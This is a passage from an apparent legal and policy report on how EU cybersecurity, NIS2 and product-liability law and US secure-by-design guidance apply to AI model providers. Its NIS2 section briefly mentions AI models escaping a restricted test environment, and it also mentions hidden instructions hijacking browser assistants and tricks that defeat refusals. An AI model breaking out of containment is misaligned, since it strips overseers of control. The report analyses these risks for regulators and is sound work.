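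All three companies offered business customers some protection against intellectual property claims. If someone sued a customer, claiming that the model had copied their code, the provider would defend the customer, subject to conditions. For Copilot, one condition was that the customer had switched on a filter that blocks suggestions matching public code. These indemnities did not cover claims by people whose data a hacker stole.

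Even a successful claim for breach of contract might recover little. Anthropic's commercial terms generally limited its liability to the fees the customer had paid in the previous 12 months. A company that spent $60,000 a year on the model and lost $5 million in a break-in could normally recover at most $60,000. Large customers can negotiate better terms. But no contract can transfer the manufacturer's duties under the Act, so the authority would still fine the software company. Liability law determines whether victims can claim compensation directly from the provider.

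### Whether the provider should share responsibility

The main argument for leaving responsibility with the software company is that it can best prevent harm. It knows what the program is for, what data it handles and who might attack it, while the model's provider may see only a request for a login page. The same function can be harmless in a private test and dangerous in a hospital. The company also decides how much to review the code, and it saves money by reviewing less. If providers paid for the flaws, careless companies would have less reason to test.

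The argument is weaker when the same mistake occurs in many products. Suppose a model leaves out an access check in one of every 200 login pages it writes, and 10,000 companies each use it to write a login page. About 50 of them will have the same weakness. Each company that notices will probably treat it as a one-off mistake and fix only its own program, while an attacker who recognises the pattern can search for the others. The model's provider is best placed to discover the pattern and correct it in the next version.

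Flawed textbooks and popular forum answers have also spread insecure code to many products, and nobody holds their writers responsible for it. But a model provider can warn its paying customers and test its model at a scale no individual writer could manage. A stronger objection to making providers liable for every flaw is that a model's output depends heavily on the request. A provider could test thousands of common requests and still miss the combination that causes a flaw in a particular product, and it would then be liable for decisions it never saw.

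The Act's duty to report a component's flaws to its maintainer does not cover a model used as a tool, because the model is not a component of the finished program. A company that notices its coding agent repeatedly making the same mistake does not have to tell the provider, and the provider does not have to tell its other customers.

A duty to warn would fill this gap while keeping the manufacturer responsible. Providers would have to test their coding models for common flaws, publish the results and alert customers when they find a systematic error. Customers could then search for that error in code they have already shipped, which correcting the next model would not fix.

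## Whether AI developers are regulated entities under the NIS2 Directive

The Cyber Resilience Act does not cover a hosted model that customers reach only through a browser or a programming interface. The EU's main security law for such online services is the NIS2 Directive, which places duties on organisations in listed sectors. A large provider that sells access to a hosted model probably falls under NIS2 as a cloud company. If so, it must secure its own systems, but NIS2 does little to control what customers do with the model.

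### Sector, size and place

*Directive (EU) 2022/2555* (2022), the official text of NIS2, lists eleven sectors of high criticality in Annex I, including energy, health and digital infrastructure, and seven other critical sectors in Annex II, including food, waste management and research. Both annexes name the types of organisation covered within each sector. Neither mentions AI developers or companies that sell installed software, so a model provider falls under NIS2 only if it fits a type written for other businesses.

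NIS2 usually covers an organisation of a listed type only if it is at least medium-sized. Under the EU's general definition, that means 50 or more staff, or a turnover and balance sheet that both exceed €10 million. An Annex I organisation above the medium-sized range, which ends at 250 staff, is normally an "essential" entity. Most other covered organisations are "important" entities. Both have the same security and reporting duties, but authorities can inspect essential entities at random and generally act against important ones only when something suggests a breach.

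NIS2 also covers smaller organisations if, for example, their failure could seriously affect public safety. This exception applies only to the listed types of organisation, so it would not cover an AI developer that fits none of them, even if the economy came to depend heavily on its model. National legislators may be able to cover such a developer, because Article 5 allows stricter national rules.

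Most entities answer to the member state where they are established. Cloud and managed service providers answer to the state where they mainly take their cybersecurity decisions. Suppose an American provider takes those decisions in California, and has 200 staff in Dublin and 50 in Munich. It answers to the member state where it carries out its cybersecurity operations or, if that is unclear, to Ireland, where it has the most employees. A cloud provider with no EU office must appoint a representative in a member state where it offers its service. If it doesn't, any member state where it provides the service can take legal action against it.

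### Which type a model provider might be

| What the provider offers | Closest type in NIS2 | Fit | Class if the provider is large |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hosted model through a programming interface | Cloud computing service provider | Strong | Essential |
| Chat website for consumers | Cloud computing service provider, or perhaps online search engine | Contestable | Essential as a cloud provider, important as a search engine |
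| Continuous scanning of business clients' networks | Managed security service provider | Strong | Essential |
| Open weights only | Research organisation | Contestable | Important |

#### Hosted models

The NIS2 Directive defines a cloud computing service as a digital service that offers on-demand administration of, and broad remote access to, a "scalable and elastic pool of shareable computing resources". Recital 33 explains these terms, and an API for a hosted model fits nearly all of them. Customers reach the model over a network from many kinds of device. The provider assigns more processors when demand rises and frees them when it falls. Many customers share the same machines, but the provider processes each customer's requests separately. Computing resources include software and applications as well as servers, and the recital names software as a service as a form of cloud computing.

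The weakest point is on-demand administration, which the recital describes as a customer's ability to obtain capabilities such as server time or storage without help from the provider's staff. A customer who only sends text to a model does not administer a server, but neither do most customers of software as a service. A business customer can also usually create access keys, choose a model and increase its usage without contacting the provider's staff.

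It is less clear whether a consumer chat website counts as cloud computing. Annex II lists online marketplaces, search engines and social networks separately, which would hardly have been necessary if every online service with user accounts were cloud computing. A provider could argue that its chat service is also a finished consumer service, but one that neither annex mentions. The question matters little for a company that also sells a programming interface, since one covered service is enough to bring the company under NIS2.

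Restricting access to selected customers would probably not take a provider outside NIS2. Recital 33 includes in cloud computing both private clouds, which serve a single organisation, and community clouds, which serve a defined group. The roughly 40 firms with early access to Claude Mythos Preview could be such a group.

In its July action plan, the European Commission discussed NIS2 mainly as a framework for critical sectors, and the AI Act as the framework for providers of the most capable models. That division reflects the laws' main purposes and does not exempt a model provider whose service meets a definition in NIS2.

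#### Managed scanning

A managed service provider helps customers install, manage, operate or maintain their IT systems, on site or remotely. One that helps with cybersecurity risk management is a managed security service provider. Annex I lists both under a heading limited to services for businesses.

A model provider might sell companies a service in which its agent scans their networks every night and gives the IT staff a ranked list of flaws to patch. This would fit the definition well, because finding and ranking flaws is a central part of managing cybersecurity risk and the definition does not require people to do the work.

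A provider fits the definition of a managed security service provider much less well if it only supplies a tool and the customer decides what to scan and what to do with the results. In the scanning case, the consultant who examines the router is closer to being a managed security service provider than the model's developer is, although a consultant who works alone would normally be too small for NIS2. Anthropic's own searches of other companies' browsers and operating systems are not a managed service, because Anthropic was examining products rather than helping anyone run their systems.

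#### Open weights

A company that publishes a model's weights for download does not run the model for anyone, so the release is neither a cloud service nor a managed service. The company might still be a research organisation, which the European Union defines as an entity, other than an educational institution, whose primary goal is applied research or experimental development with a view to using the results commercially.

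A young lab that spends nearly all its money on training models and plans to sell services based on them fits this definition quite well, but a non-profit that gives its models away with no commercial plans does not. Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI are in between. They do a lot of research, but a company that earns its money from subscriptions can argue that its primary goal is to sell a service, just as a carmaker with a large laboratory can argue that its primary goal is to sell cars.

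Even if an AI lab meets the definition of a research organisation, NIS2 may not reach it if it is based outside the EU. The duty to appoint a representative covers cloud and managed service providers, among others, but not research organisations. It is therefore unclear which member state, if any, would have jurisdiction over an American or Chinese lab that publishes weights and has no EU establishment.

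### What a covered provider has to do

Essential and important entities must take "appropriate and proportionate" measures to manage the risks to their systems. The minimum list in Article 21 includes incident handling, backups, supply-chain security, vulnerability handling, staff training, encryption and access control. The measures must reflect the state of the art, but authorities must also consider the cost of implementing them, the entity's size and its exposure to attack.

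NIS2 fills part of the gap that the Cyber Resilience Act leaves for hosted models. Its definition of a vulnerability covers flaws in services as well as products. If hidden instructions in a web page can make a browser-based assistant reveal a customer's files, that weakness is a vulnerability under NIS2. The provider must handle it as part of its general risk management, so NIS2 does not ban launching a service with known exploitable flaws.

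After a significant incident, the provider has 24 hours to give an early warning and 72 hours to submit a fuller notification, the same deadlines that manufacturers have under the Cyber Resilience Act. A final report is due within a month of that notification. An incident is significant if it could severely disrupt the provider's service, cause it severe financial loss or cause considerable damage to others. The provider may also have to tell its customers. In May 2026 a group of national and EU cybersecurity officials agreed on common templates for these reports, according to MLex's *EU cyber agencies back common cybersecurity incident reporting templates* (2026). A future implementing act is expected to make the templates mandatory.

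Member states must set the maximum fine for essential entities at no less than €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For important entities, the figures are €7 million and 1.4%. Under the minimum for essential entities, a provider whose group has a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €400 million.

Managers can also be personally liable for failing to ensure that the entity complies. If an essential entity misses a deadline to correct its failings, the authority can ask for its chief executive to be temporarily banned from managing the company. The authority cannot seek this ban against important entities.

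### Why the duties do not cover customers' conduct

In the misuse case, a criminal persuades a hosted model to help break into a hospital. The model's provider has suffered no incident, because its service worked normally and nobody compromised its data. The provider must tell customers about serious threats that may affect them, but the hospital may not be a customer. The position would change if the criminal had used a stolen account, because the provider's access controls might have failed.

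The best argument for a wider duty is that Article 21 requires measures to minimise the impact of incidents on an entity's customers "and on other services", which an authority could read as requiring a provider to prevent people from using its service to attack others. The phrase more naturally covers an outage or break-in at the provider that spreads to other companies, because it concerns the impact of incidents and the article is about the security of the entity's own systems.

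This argument is stronger in the escape case. The duty to manage risk covers all the systems an entity uses in its operations, which would include the computers where a lab tests its models. OpenAI's models got out of a restricted environment, and an authority could treat that as a failure of access control. The Anthropic incidents fit less well because those models already had an internet connection and did not have to break out. A lab might also avoid the duty by testing its models in a separate legal entity that offers no covered service.

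It is doubtful that a lab has to report an escape. Article 23 refers to incidents with a significant impact on the provision of the entity's services, and a lab's services may run normally throughout an escape. However, the article also counts damage to other people as a sign of significance, so an authority could conclude that the lab must report. A victim that falls under NIS2 has to report a significant break-in, but only once it knows about it, and it may not know until the lab tells it.

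### Hospitals and grid operators

NIS2 affects the victim in the misuse case much more directly than it affects the AI developer. Annex I lists healthcare providers and electricity network operators, and the larger ones are normally essential entities. Each must protect its own systems, regardless of who attacks them or with what tools.

Suppose the maker of a hospital's remote-access system publishes a patch on 1 March 2027, and the hospital installs patches on the last Friday of each month. A criminal uses an AI model to work out the flaw from the patch, then exploits the flaw on 10 March to lock the patient records. The break-in does not prove that the hospital breached NIS2, which requires appropriate measures, not the prevention of every attack. An authority would ask how exposed the system was, how severe the flaw was, what faster patching would have cost, and whether the hospital had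 backups and had separated its patient records from the rest of the network.

A monthly patching schedule for an internet-facing system would be hard to defend. In its July plan, the European Commission told operators in critical sectors to expect more frequent AI-powered attacks and to patch faster, and told member states to consider these risks when supervising those operators. The plan isn't binding, but it is evidence of what the state of the art now requires. If the criminal had used a zero-day, there would have been no patch to install, and the authority would look mainly at the hospital's other defences. A hospital with an old, unpatchable medical scanner is in a similar position and may have to isolate the machine.

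Hospitals can get help finding serious flaws, because a national CSIRT must be able to scan an entity's systems when the entity asks. The Commission also encourages operators to use AI models, including open-source ones, to find flaws themselves. A public hospital may face a smaller fine or none, because member states decide whether and how much to fine public administration bodies.

#### Pressure through contracts

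Essential and important entities must consider the vulnerabilities of each direct supplier, the quality of its products and its security practices, including how it develops software. A grid operator that buys an AI scanner from a model provider therefore has good reason to ask how the provider protects the scan results, who can see them and how quickly it will report a break-in. The operator can write the answers into the contract. A provider that wants customers in critical sectors will need to satisfy many such requests even if NIS2 doesn't apply to it directly.

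This pressure has limits. If a software firm builds a model into the grid operator's maintenance program, the firm is the direct supplier and the model's provider is only an indirect one. More importantly, customers bargain for their own protection. The grid operator wants to know that the scanner won't leak its network plans, but it has little reason to pay for stronger checks on the provider's other customers. In the misuse case, the hospital may have no contract with the provider.

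The NIS Cooperation Group, made up of the member states, the Commission and ENISA, can assess the security risks of particular critical technology supply chains. The Commission decides which services, systems or products may be assessed, after consulting the group and ENISA. Entities covered by NIS2 must take the results into account when they choose their supply-chain security measures. If the Commission chose hosted AI models, the results could influence how thousands of organisations buy them.

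Banks and other financial firms follow DORA in place of the NIS2 rules on risk management, incident reporting and supervision. DORA also covers resilience testing and risks from technology suppliers, so a bank that uses a hosted model has to manage its dependence on the provider. Unlike NIS2, DORA lets EU financial supervisors designate a technology supplier as critical to the sector and oversee it directly. A model provider could be designated if enough banks came to depend on it. Supervisors would then oversee the risk that the provider's failures pose to financial firms, but would not generally check whether criminals can misuse the model.

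### National laws and the 2026 proposal

Member states had until October 2024 to write NIS2 into national law, but many had only recently done so, or were still doing so, when the law firm Cobalt commented on the Commission's 2026 cybersecurity proposals. A directive cannot by itself impose duties on a private company, so a state's authorities cannot enforce NIS2 against companies until the state passes its own law.

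A country's delay in transposing NIS2 can have a wider effect for cloud providers than for hospitals. A hospital falls under the jurisdiction of the country where it is established, but a cloud provider falls under the jurisdiction of a single member state for its services across the EU. If that state is late, the provider may have no enforceable NIS2 duties anywhere in the EU, while its customers in other countries already have theirs.

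The European Commission's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (January 2026) would clarify the scope of NIS2 for healthcare providers, electricity producers and chemical companies, and add operators of submarine data cables and providers of digital identity wallets. None of the scope changes that the Commission explains in the recitals concerns AI developers, and the definition of cloud computing would stay the same. The case for covering hosted models would therefore be as strong as before.

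The proposal would create a category of "small mid-caps", companies somewhat larger than medium-sized ones, and would generally class those in Annex I sectors as important rather than essential entities. A model provider with 400 staff that is essential today could become important, with lower maximum fines and no routine inspections. Providers could also use a European cybersecurity certificate to show compliance, which would spare them some audits.

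The biggest change for open-weight developers is that every essential or important entity based outside the EU would need an EU representative if it offers services there. This would close much of the gap for foreign research organisations, although a lab could still argue that publishing weights is not offering a service.

The proposal would add a duty for a hospital hit by ransomware to tell the CSIRT, on request, whether it received a ransom demand and whether it paid. Reports of ransomware attacks would also have to describe how the attackers got in. The reports would not have to identify the attackers' tools, so authorities would not routinely learn whether the attackers used an AI model.

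Contractual pressure on model providers could weaken. The Commission plans guidelines on how much information entities should request from suppliers, partly to stop entities from passing their own obligations on to companies outside NIS2. Standard questions could spare a model provider hundreds of different questionnaires, but they could also leave out questions specific to AI, such as how often hidden instructions succeed in hijacking the model.

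The changes are still some way from becoming law. The Council, where national governments negotiate EU legislation, was due to start its detailed reading of the NIS2 amendments only at the end of May, according to the Council of the EU's *Progress report* (2026). Negotiations on the companion proposal, a new Cybersecurity Act, were continuing in late November, when Le Monde Informatique's *Cybersecurity Act* (2026) reported that member states had dropped the idea of naming high-risk countries. In October, the Council agreed its position on a separate package that would let entities report incidents through a single entry point run by ENISA, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026).

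## What US secure-by-design guidance asks of AI developers, and what binds them

The United States has no general equivalent of the Cyber Resilience Act or NIS2. Federal agencies publish guidance on how companies should build secure software. The guidance explicitly covers AI models, including hosted ones, but it is voluntary. It has legal effects mainly when a provider sells to the government, makes a false promise about security or has to defend its conduct in court.

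### What "secure by design" means

Until 2023, US agencies mostly gave security advice to customers, such as installing patches quickly and changing default passwords. In April of that year, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published a white paper asking software makers to take on more of the security work. CISA compares this approach to car safety in the 1960s, when seatbelts and stronger frames saved more lives than better responses to accidents did. CISA and 13 other governments updated the guidance that October, according to Axios' *CISA lays out how to practice secure-by-design* (2023). They urged makers to take responsibility for their customers' security and to be open about their own record.

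A software maker can often remove a whole class of flaws at once. In an SQL injection attack, for example, an attacker types a database command into a search box and the program runs it. If a company requires its programmers to keep users' text separate from commands, the attack stops working everywhere in its products, even in places nobody has checked. CISA also wants products to be secure without customers having to change settings or pay extra.

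*CISA review makes the case for eliminating vulnerability classes* (Zorz, 2026) describes the agency's evidence for this approach. CISA attributes most break-ins in fiscal years 2024 and 2025 to opportunistic criminals who scanned the internet for known flaws. In its catalogue of exploited flaws, 41.5% belong to types that have been on a list of the 25 most dangerous nearly every year since 2019.

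Zabierek and Lord (2026), in *Introducing the Software Safety Institute*, argue that AI models are now finding these same old types of flaw, and that the makers who left them in are responsible. Both used to lead CISA's programme and now run a nonprofit that promotes the idea, so they are not neutral. Many of the flaws that Claude Mythos Preview found had escaped skilled researchers for years, but a flaw that is hard to find can still be easy to prevent. On their view, the router's maker is responsible for the zero-day in the scanning case, and the model only exposed an old mistake.

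### The 2024 pledge

In May 2024 CISA announced that 68 companies, including Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and the AI data company Scale AI, had signed its voluntary *Secure by Design Pledge*. Signers promise to work in good faith towards seven goals over one year. The pledge covers enterprise software, cloud services and software as a service, so it applies to a hosted model sold to businesses, which the Cyber Resilience Act generally does not cover. The pledge does not cover consumer products, though companies may include them.

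| Goal | What the provider of a coding model might do |
| --- | --- |
| More multi-factor authentication | Require a second login step for business accounts by default |
| Fewer default passwords | Give each customer a unique initial password |
| Fewer flaws of a whole class | Write new parts of its service in languages that prevent memory errors |
| Wider use of security patches | Update its installed coding agent automatically |
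| A vulnerability disclosure policy | Authorise good-faith testing of its products and promise not to sue testers |
| Accurate public records of flaws | Publish serious flaws that customers must patch or that attackers are using |
| Evidence of intrusions | Give customers logs of sign-ins and data access at no extra charge |

A provider could choose prompt injection as the class of flaw to reduce, but CISA's examples are all flaws programmers already know how to prevent. The disclosure goal covers only the signer's own products, so a lab would promise to let outsiders test its service but would promise nothing about flaws its model finds in other companies' software.

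CISA does not enforce the pledge or check whether signers keep it. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears in a version of CISA's *Secure by Design Pledge Signers* that lists 267 companies. The total had reached 367 by June 2026, according to Bright Defense's *CISA Pledge Adds Vendor Review Signal* (2026), so either may have joined after that version.

Jack Cable, who helped lead the programme, said halfway through the first year that it had exceeded expectations (The Record, *CISA's Jack Cable on secure-by-design pledge progress*). He was judging his own project, and because signers choose how to measure their progress, it is hard to know what they would have done without the pledge.

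### Whether CISA still maintains the programme

Cable left CISA in January 2025, and the programme's other two leaders, Bob Lord and Lauren Zabierek, announced their departures in April, according to MeriTalk's *Former CISA Officials to Continue Secure by Design Efforts at IST*. Cybersecurity Dive reported at the time that the programme's future was in doubt. CISA's acting director, Bridget Bean, told CyberScoop that the agency's approach was evolving but that it remained committed to the principles.

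CISA has continued to promote secure-by-design practices, citing them in its December 2025 bulletin, *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses*. In July 2026 it issued guidance on vulnerability disclosure programmes with the National Security Agency and partners from Japan, the UK and the Netherlands, according to Jamison (2026) in *CISA, International Partners Issue Guidance on Vulnerability Disclosure Programs*. Its August 2026 review of vulnerabilities sets a baseline before AI-enabled discovery becomes more widespread, according to the notice in NASCUS's *Recent Cybersecurity Alerts/Updates*.

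However, CISA has fewer staff to persuade companies to follow the advice. Geller (2026), in *CISA promises proactive defense in new strategic plan*, describes an agency that was still recovering from major workforce cuts in October. CISA has also moved its announcement of the pledge to an archive of outdated material. Private groups have taken on some of the work. In July 2026 the Center for Internet Security and SAFECode expanded the AI coverage in their own guide, according to the Center's *CIS and SAFECode Release Secure by Design v1.1* (2026).

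### What the guidance asks of AI developers

*Software Must Be Secure by Design, and Artificial Intelligence Is No Exception*, published by Lai and Spring in August 2023, sets out CISA's position that AI is software and that its developers should follow the same security practices as other software makers. Lai and Spring want AI developers to use standard vulnerability identifiers and to include models and their data in software bills of materials, which are lists of a product's components. They consider AI-specific attacks important mainly once the rest of the system is secure, because an intruder who can break into the server through an ordinary flaw does not need to trick the model.

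Lai and Spring's advice covers "every model, every system, every time", and a company faces no fine if it disagrees. They did not have to decide whether model weights are computer code, which remains unclear under the Cyber Resilience Act.

That November, CISA (2023) and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre released joint guidelines for building AI systems securely, which 23 cybersecurity organisations endorsed. The most detailed US guidance came in July 2024 from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that develops technical standards. Booth, Souppaya and colleagues (2024), in *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models*, extended NIST's general framework for secure software development to AI. They wrote for model providers, integrators and organisations that buy AI systems. Their recommendations include:

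- limiting access to model weights, and considering whether to prevent all human access
- checking training data for tampering, and recording where it came from
- separating and monitoring the environments used to develop models
- scanning models obtained from others before using them
- testing a model for vulnerabilities again after retraining it
- deciding in advance when to stop using a model or return to an earlier version.

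Booth and colleagues exclude the deployment and operation of AI systems from their scope. They also do not distinguish between code written by people and code written by AI, because they assume developers will check all code before using it. When a software company uses a model to write code, this leaves the company responsible for reviewing that code, as under the Cyber Resilience Act.

### Whether any of it addresses harm to others

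Booth and colleagues define dual-use foundation models partly by the harm they could do, including through "automated vulnerability discovery and exploitation", a phrase that appears only in the glossary. They don't recommend that providers limit this ability, check who their customers are or watch for attacks on outsiders. The threats they tell developers to consider are mainly to the model, its data and the systems around it.

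Protecting the model can still protect other people, because a thief who copied a hacking model's weights could run it outside the provider's control. The advice on development environments is also relevant to the escape case, because Booth and colleagues treat evaluation as part of development. They suggest isolating environments from one another and sending an alert when activity involving a model passes a risk threshold. A lab that followed this advice carefully might have noticed that a test had an open internet connection. But the advice is meant to keep attackers out of the lab's systems, so a lab could follow it and still overlook a model that attacks someone else.

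CISA's definition of secure by design is a weak basis for arguing that an AI provider has a duty to protect people who are not its customers. A critic could also rely on the definition because it covers attackers gaining access to "devices, data, and connected infrastructure" without specifying whose. But Lai and Spring, who quote it, elsewhere ask makers to treat "the security of the customers" as a core business requirement, and they leave the misuse of AI to a future post.

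NIST addresses misuse in a separate draft, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. The second version, from January 2025, includes advice on cyberattacks and asks developers to assess, before releasing a model, how people could misuse it. The draft addresses misuse much more directly than the secure-by-design guidance does, but it is also voluntary.

### Selling to the government

The government can make voluntary practices compulsory for its suppliers by buying only from companies that follow them. From 2022 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees how federal agencies are run, required agencies to get statements from software producers that they followed practices from NIST's framework. The requirement covered cloud-based software, so it could have applied to a hosted model. If a producer could not sign, the agency needed an extension from OMB to keep using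 the product, according to Inside Government Contracts' *OMB Rescinds the Common Form Secure Software Attestation Requirement* (2026).

In January 2024, Spring (2024) proposed that a forthcoming standard form from OMB and CISA incorporate NIST's planned additions for generative AI. OMB and CISA issued the form in March, but NIST did not finish the additions until July.

In January 2025 President Biden ordered officials to write the attestation process into the general rules for federal purchasing. President Trump withdrew that instruction in June, and Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified* (2026) reports that many in industry saw this as a sign that the administration disliked the attestation requirement. On 23 January 2026 OMB abolished the requirement in Memorandum M-26-05. Mayer Brown's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Memoranda* (2026) quotes the memorandum's criticism of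 "unproven and burdensome software accounting processes". Agencies must now set their own security requirements based on risk. They may still use the attestation form, according to Mondaq's *OMB Rescinds Biden Era Software Security Memoranda*.

Lipner, the executive director of SAFECode, argues in *Changing the Landscape for Software Security Attestation* that the requirement was not especially burdensome, because any company with a mature security programme would almost certainly meet NIST's framework anyway. This is plausible for a large AI developer. A small firm without such a programme would have had more work to do, but the government also had more reason to ask about its security.

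A provider's duties now depend on its contracts with each agency. A hosted model generally needs approval under FedRAMP, the federal programme that reviews the security of cloud services. Simon and colleagues add that defence contractors handling sensitive unclassified information must meet specific security controls. These rules protect the government's data, but they don't protect a hospital from a criminal who attacks it with the same model.

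Private buyers can also use contracts this way. In August 2026 more than 200 companies signed an open letter on cyber defence in the age of AI, but the letter set no binding targets. *The Collective Cyber Defense letter wrote your next vendor questionnaire* (2026), an opinion piece in CyberScoop, urges business customers to ask suppliers about the letter's three measures: coverage, speed of containment and whether fixes work.

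### False claims about security

The False Claims Act penalises companies that knowingly submit false claims for government money. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth, and courts can award three times the government's loss plus penalties. Private individuals can sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of the proceeds.

In July 2025 Illumina, a US maker of machines that read DNA, agreed to pay $9.8 million to settle a False Claims Act case. According to the Justice Department's *Illumina Inc. to Pay $9.8M to Resolve False Claims Act Allegations*, the government alleged that between 2016 and 2023 the company had sold agencies machines with vulnerable software and without an adequate security programme. It also alleged that Illumina had falsely claimed to follow standards, including NIST's. The government did not allege a break-in. A former Illumina director who had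 brought the lawsuit received $1.9 million. No court decided whether the allegations were true, but the case shows that claiming to follow a voluntary standard can expose a company to an expensive lawsuit. It is one of a series of cybersecurity settlements under the Act, according to Inside Privacy's *Latest Cybersecurity False Claims Act Settlement with Diagnostics Provider*.

Suppose a model provider sells an agency $4 million of access and states in the contract that it follows NIST's AI recommendations, although it knows that it does not monitor access to its model weights. If the statement mattered to the agency's decision to pay, and a court treated the full price as the loss, the provider could owe $12 million plus penalties. With the standard attestation form, every producer that could attest would have signed a statement. Without that form, a provider's exposure depends more on what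 it promises in each contract.

### The Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive consumers, whether or not they sell to the government. In 2017 it sued the router maker D-Link, which had advertised "advanced network security", over flaws such as passwords built into its software. A judge dismissed the claim that D-Link's practices were unfair because the FTC had not identified consumers who had been harmed. The judge let some of the deception claims proceed, and D-Link settled in 2019 and agreed to run a software security programme.

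A model provider takes the same risk if it exaggerates the security of its service, and probably also if it exaggerates its protections against misuse. If a provider advertised that its model refuses to write exploits, but a simple trick defeated the refusals, the FTC could call the advertisement deceptive. A provider would avoid this risk by making no such claim, and could reduce it by stating aims instead of promises, as Anthropic's disclosure policy does.

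The FTC can also act against a company's unfair practices even if the company has made no promises. A practice is unfair if it is likely to cause consumers substantial harm that they cannot reasonably avoid, and its benefits do not outweigh that harm. In *FTC v. Neovi* (2010), a federal appeals court held a company liable for running a website where fraudsters created cheques on other people's bank accounts, because it had done too little to verify its users. By analogy, the FTC might act against a provider that sold a hacking agent to anyone without checks. Its case against the provider of a general-purpose model with working safeguards would be much weaker.

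The current FTC seems unlikely to bring such a case. In December 2025 it set aside the order from its 2024 case against Rytr, an AI writing service it had accused of giving users the means to produce fake reviews.

### Evidence in court

Courts can treat guidance as evidence of what a careful company does, but a company that follows it can still lose. Ohio gives businesses a defence against some data breach lawsuits if their security programme reasonably conforms to a recognised framework, such as NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework.

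In California, consumers can sue a business if its failure to maintain reasonable security leads to the theft of certain unencrypted personal data. Simon and colleagues put the damages at $100 to $750 per consumer per incident. If thieves stole such data about 200,000 Californians from a model provider, the provider could owe at least $20 million. Those consumers could cite NIST's advice on protecting data. If a criminal used the model to attack a hospital, the hospital's claim would depend on tort law, and that advice would be much less useful to it.

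### Product security laws for particular devices

Some US laws require makers to secure certain products, but these laws cover a model provider only if it also sells one of those products.

| Law | Who it covers | Does it cover a model provider? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Section 524B of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act | Companies that seek federal authorisation for medical devices with software that can connect to the internet | Only if it seeks authorisation for its own device |
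| California and Oregon connected-device laws | Makers of physical devices that connect to the internet | Only if it makes such devices |
| IoT Cybersecurity Improvement Act of 2020 | Federal agencies that buy connected devices | Only indirectly, if it sells them such devices |

Section 524B requires a device maker to have a plan for handling vulnerabilities, provide patches and submit a list of software components. If a company builds a hosted model into a device that diagnoses disease from X-rays, these duties fall on the company, not the model's provider. A hospital's AI network scanner is not a medical device, because it does not diagnose or treat patients. In the misuse case, the law would matter if the criminal had got in through a device such as an infusion pump, but the duties would fall on the pump's maker.

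Since 2020, California has required makers of connected devices to include reasonable security features. The law defines a connected device as a "device, or other physical object", which excludes AI models, whether people download them or use them online. It covers the router in the scanning case but not the model that found its flaw. Device makers have no duty under the law for unaffiliated software that users add, such as a coding agent installed on a laptop. An AI lab that sold a smart speaker would have to meet the requirement for the speaker. Only public authorities can enforce the law.

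### From liability to coordination

In its National Cybersecurity Strategy of March 2023, the Biden administration proposed going beyond voluntary guidance with legislation that would make software makers liable if they failed to take reasonable precautions. The legislation would have stopped makers with market power from disclaiming all liability by contract, and given companies that followed secure development practices some protection from lawsuits. The plan was part of a broader effort to move responsibility for security from users to manufacturers, which GovCIO Media's *How CISA's 'Secure by Design' Guides Cybersecurity in Software Development* describes as a White House priority.

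Congress did not pass such a law. If it had, large AI developers might have found it harder to rely on contracts that leave customers responsible for flaws in model-written code.

The Trump administration's national cyber strategy of March 2026 favours lighter regulation and stronger action against attackers. The government has also set up Gold Eagle, a programme to coordinate the handling of flaws that AI finds. *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) reports that experts consider the government's promises about Gold Eagle overblown, but think it could help organisations decide what to patch first. Even if the programme works, it will mainly help fix existing flaws, whereas the 2023 plan would have given software makers a financial reason to prevent them.

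## When a model is a defective product under EU liability law

The EU has gone further than the liability law that the Biden administration proposed for software makers. The revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), lets people harmed by defective software claim compensation from its maker without proving that the maker was careless. They must still prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused them damage. The directive covers hosted models, most of which fall outside the Cyber Resilience Act. But it compensates only some victims for some losses, and a model that is good at hacking is not obviously defective.

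### Start date and national laws

The directive replaces one from 1985 and applies to products that reach the market from 9 December 2026. The new directive's original text excluded that day, but a correction included it, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

The directive takes effect through national laws, and many countries will miss the deadline. Reed Smith counted three member states that had finished implementing it by about August: Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania. Twelve had draft laws, seven had taken first steps, and five, including Spain and Greece, had made no known progress. The German parliament passed its law in October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). The Austrian government had not put a bill before parliament by 4 December, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026).

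As with NIS2, the directive itself does not bind private companies in a country that is late in transposing it. But courts there must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as the wording allows, and the state may owe compensation to people who suffer losses because of the delay. The existing law comes from the 1985 directive, under which it was uncertain whether software was a product.

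The new rules do not cover any model on sale today, including GPT-6.2 Astra, because these models reached the market too early. They will cover models released next year, and older products once their makers substantially modify them, which can happen through a software update. If no product safety rule sets the threshold, an update is substantial when it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the initial risk assessment did not foresee, and also increases the danger or creates a new one. Replacing the model behind a chat service with one that is much better at hacking could meet that test.

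### Products, components and free software

Software is a product under the directive whether people install it, use it over a network or subscribe to it as a service. Under recital 13, courts should treat software developers, including providers of AI systems, as manufacturers. A provider that offers its model only through a browser is therefore a manufacturer under the directive, although it is not one under the Cyber Resilience Act.

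The directive covers software in general, and a model running on a server is software. A provider that sells access through a programming interface would therefore have a weak case for arguing that its model falls outside the directive because the recital refers to AI systems, which the AI Act distinguishes from the models inside them. The argument is stronger for weights released on their own. The legislators excluded information, including "the mere source code of software", from the definition of a product, and a file of numbers that does nothing until another program loads it resembles information in that sense, unlike a package that a user can install and run.

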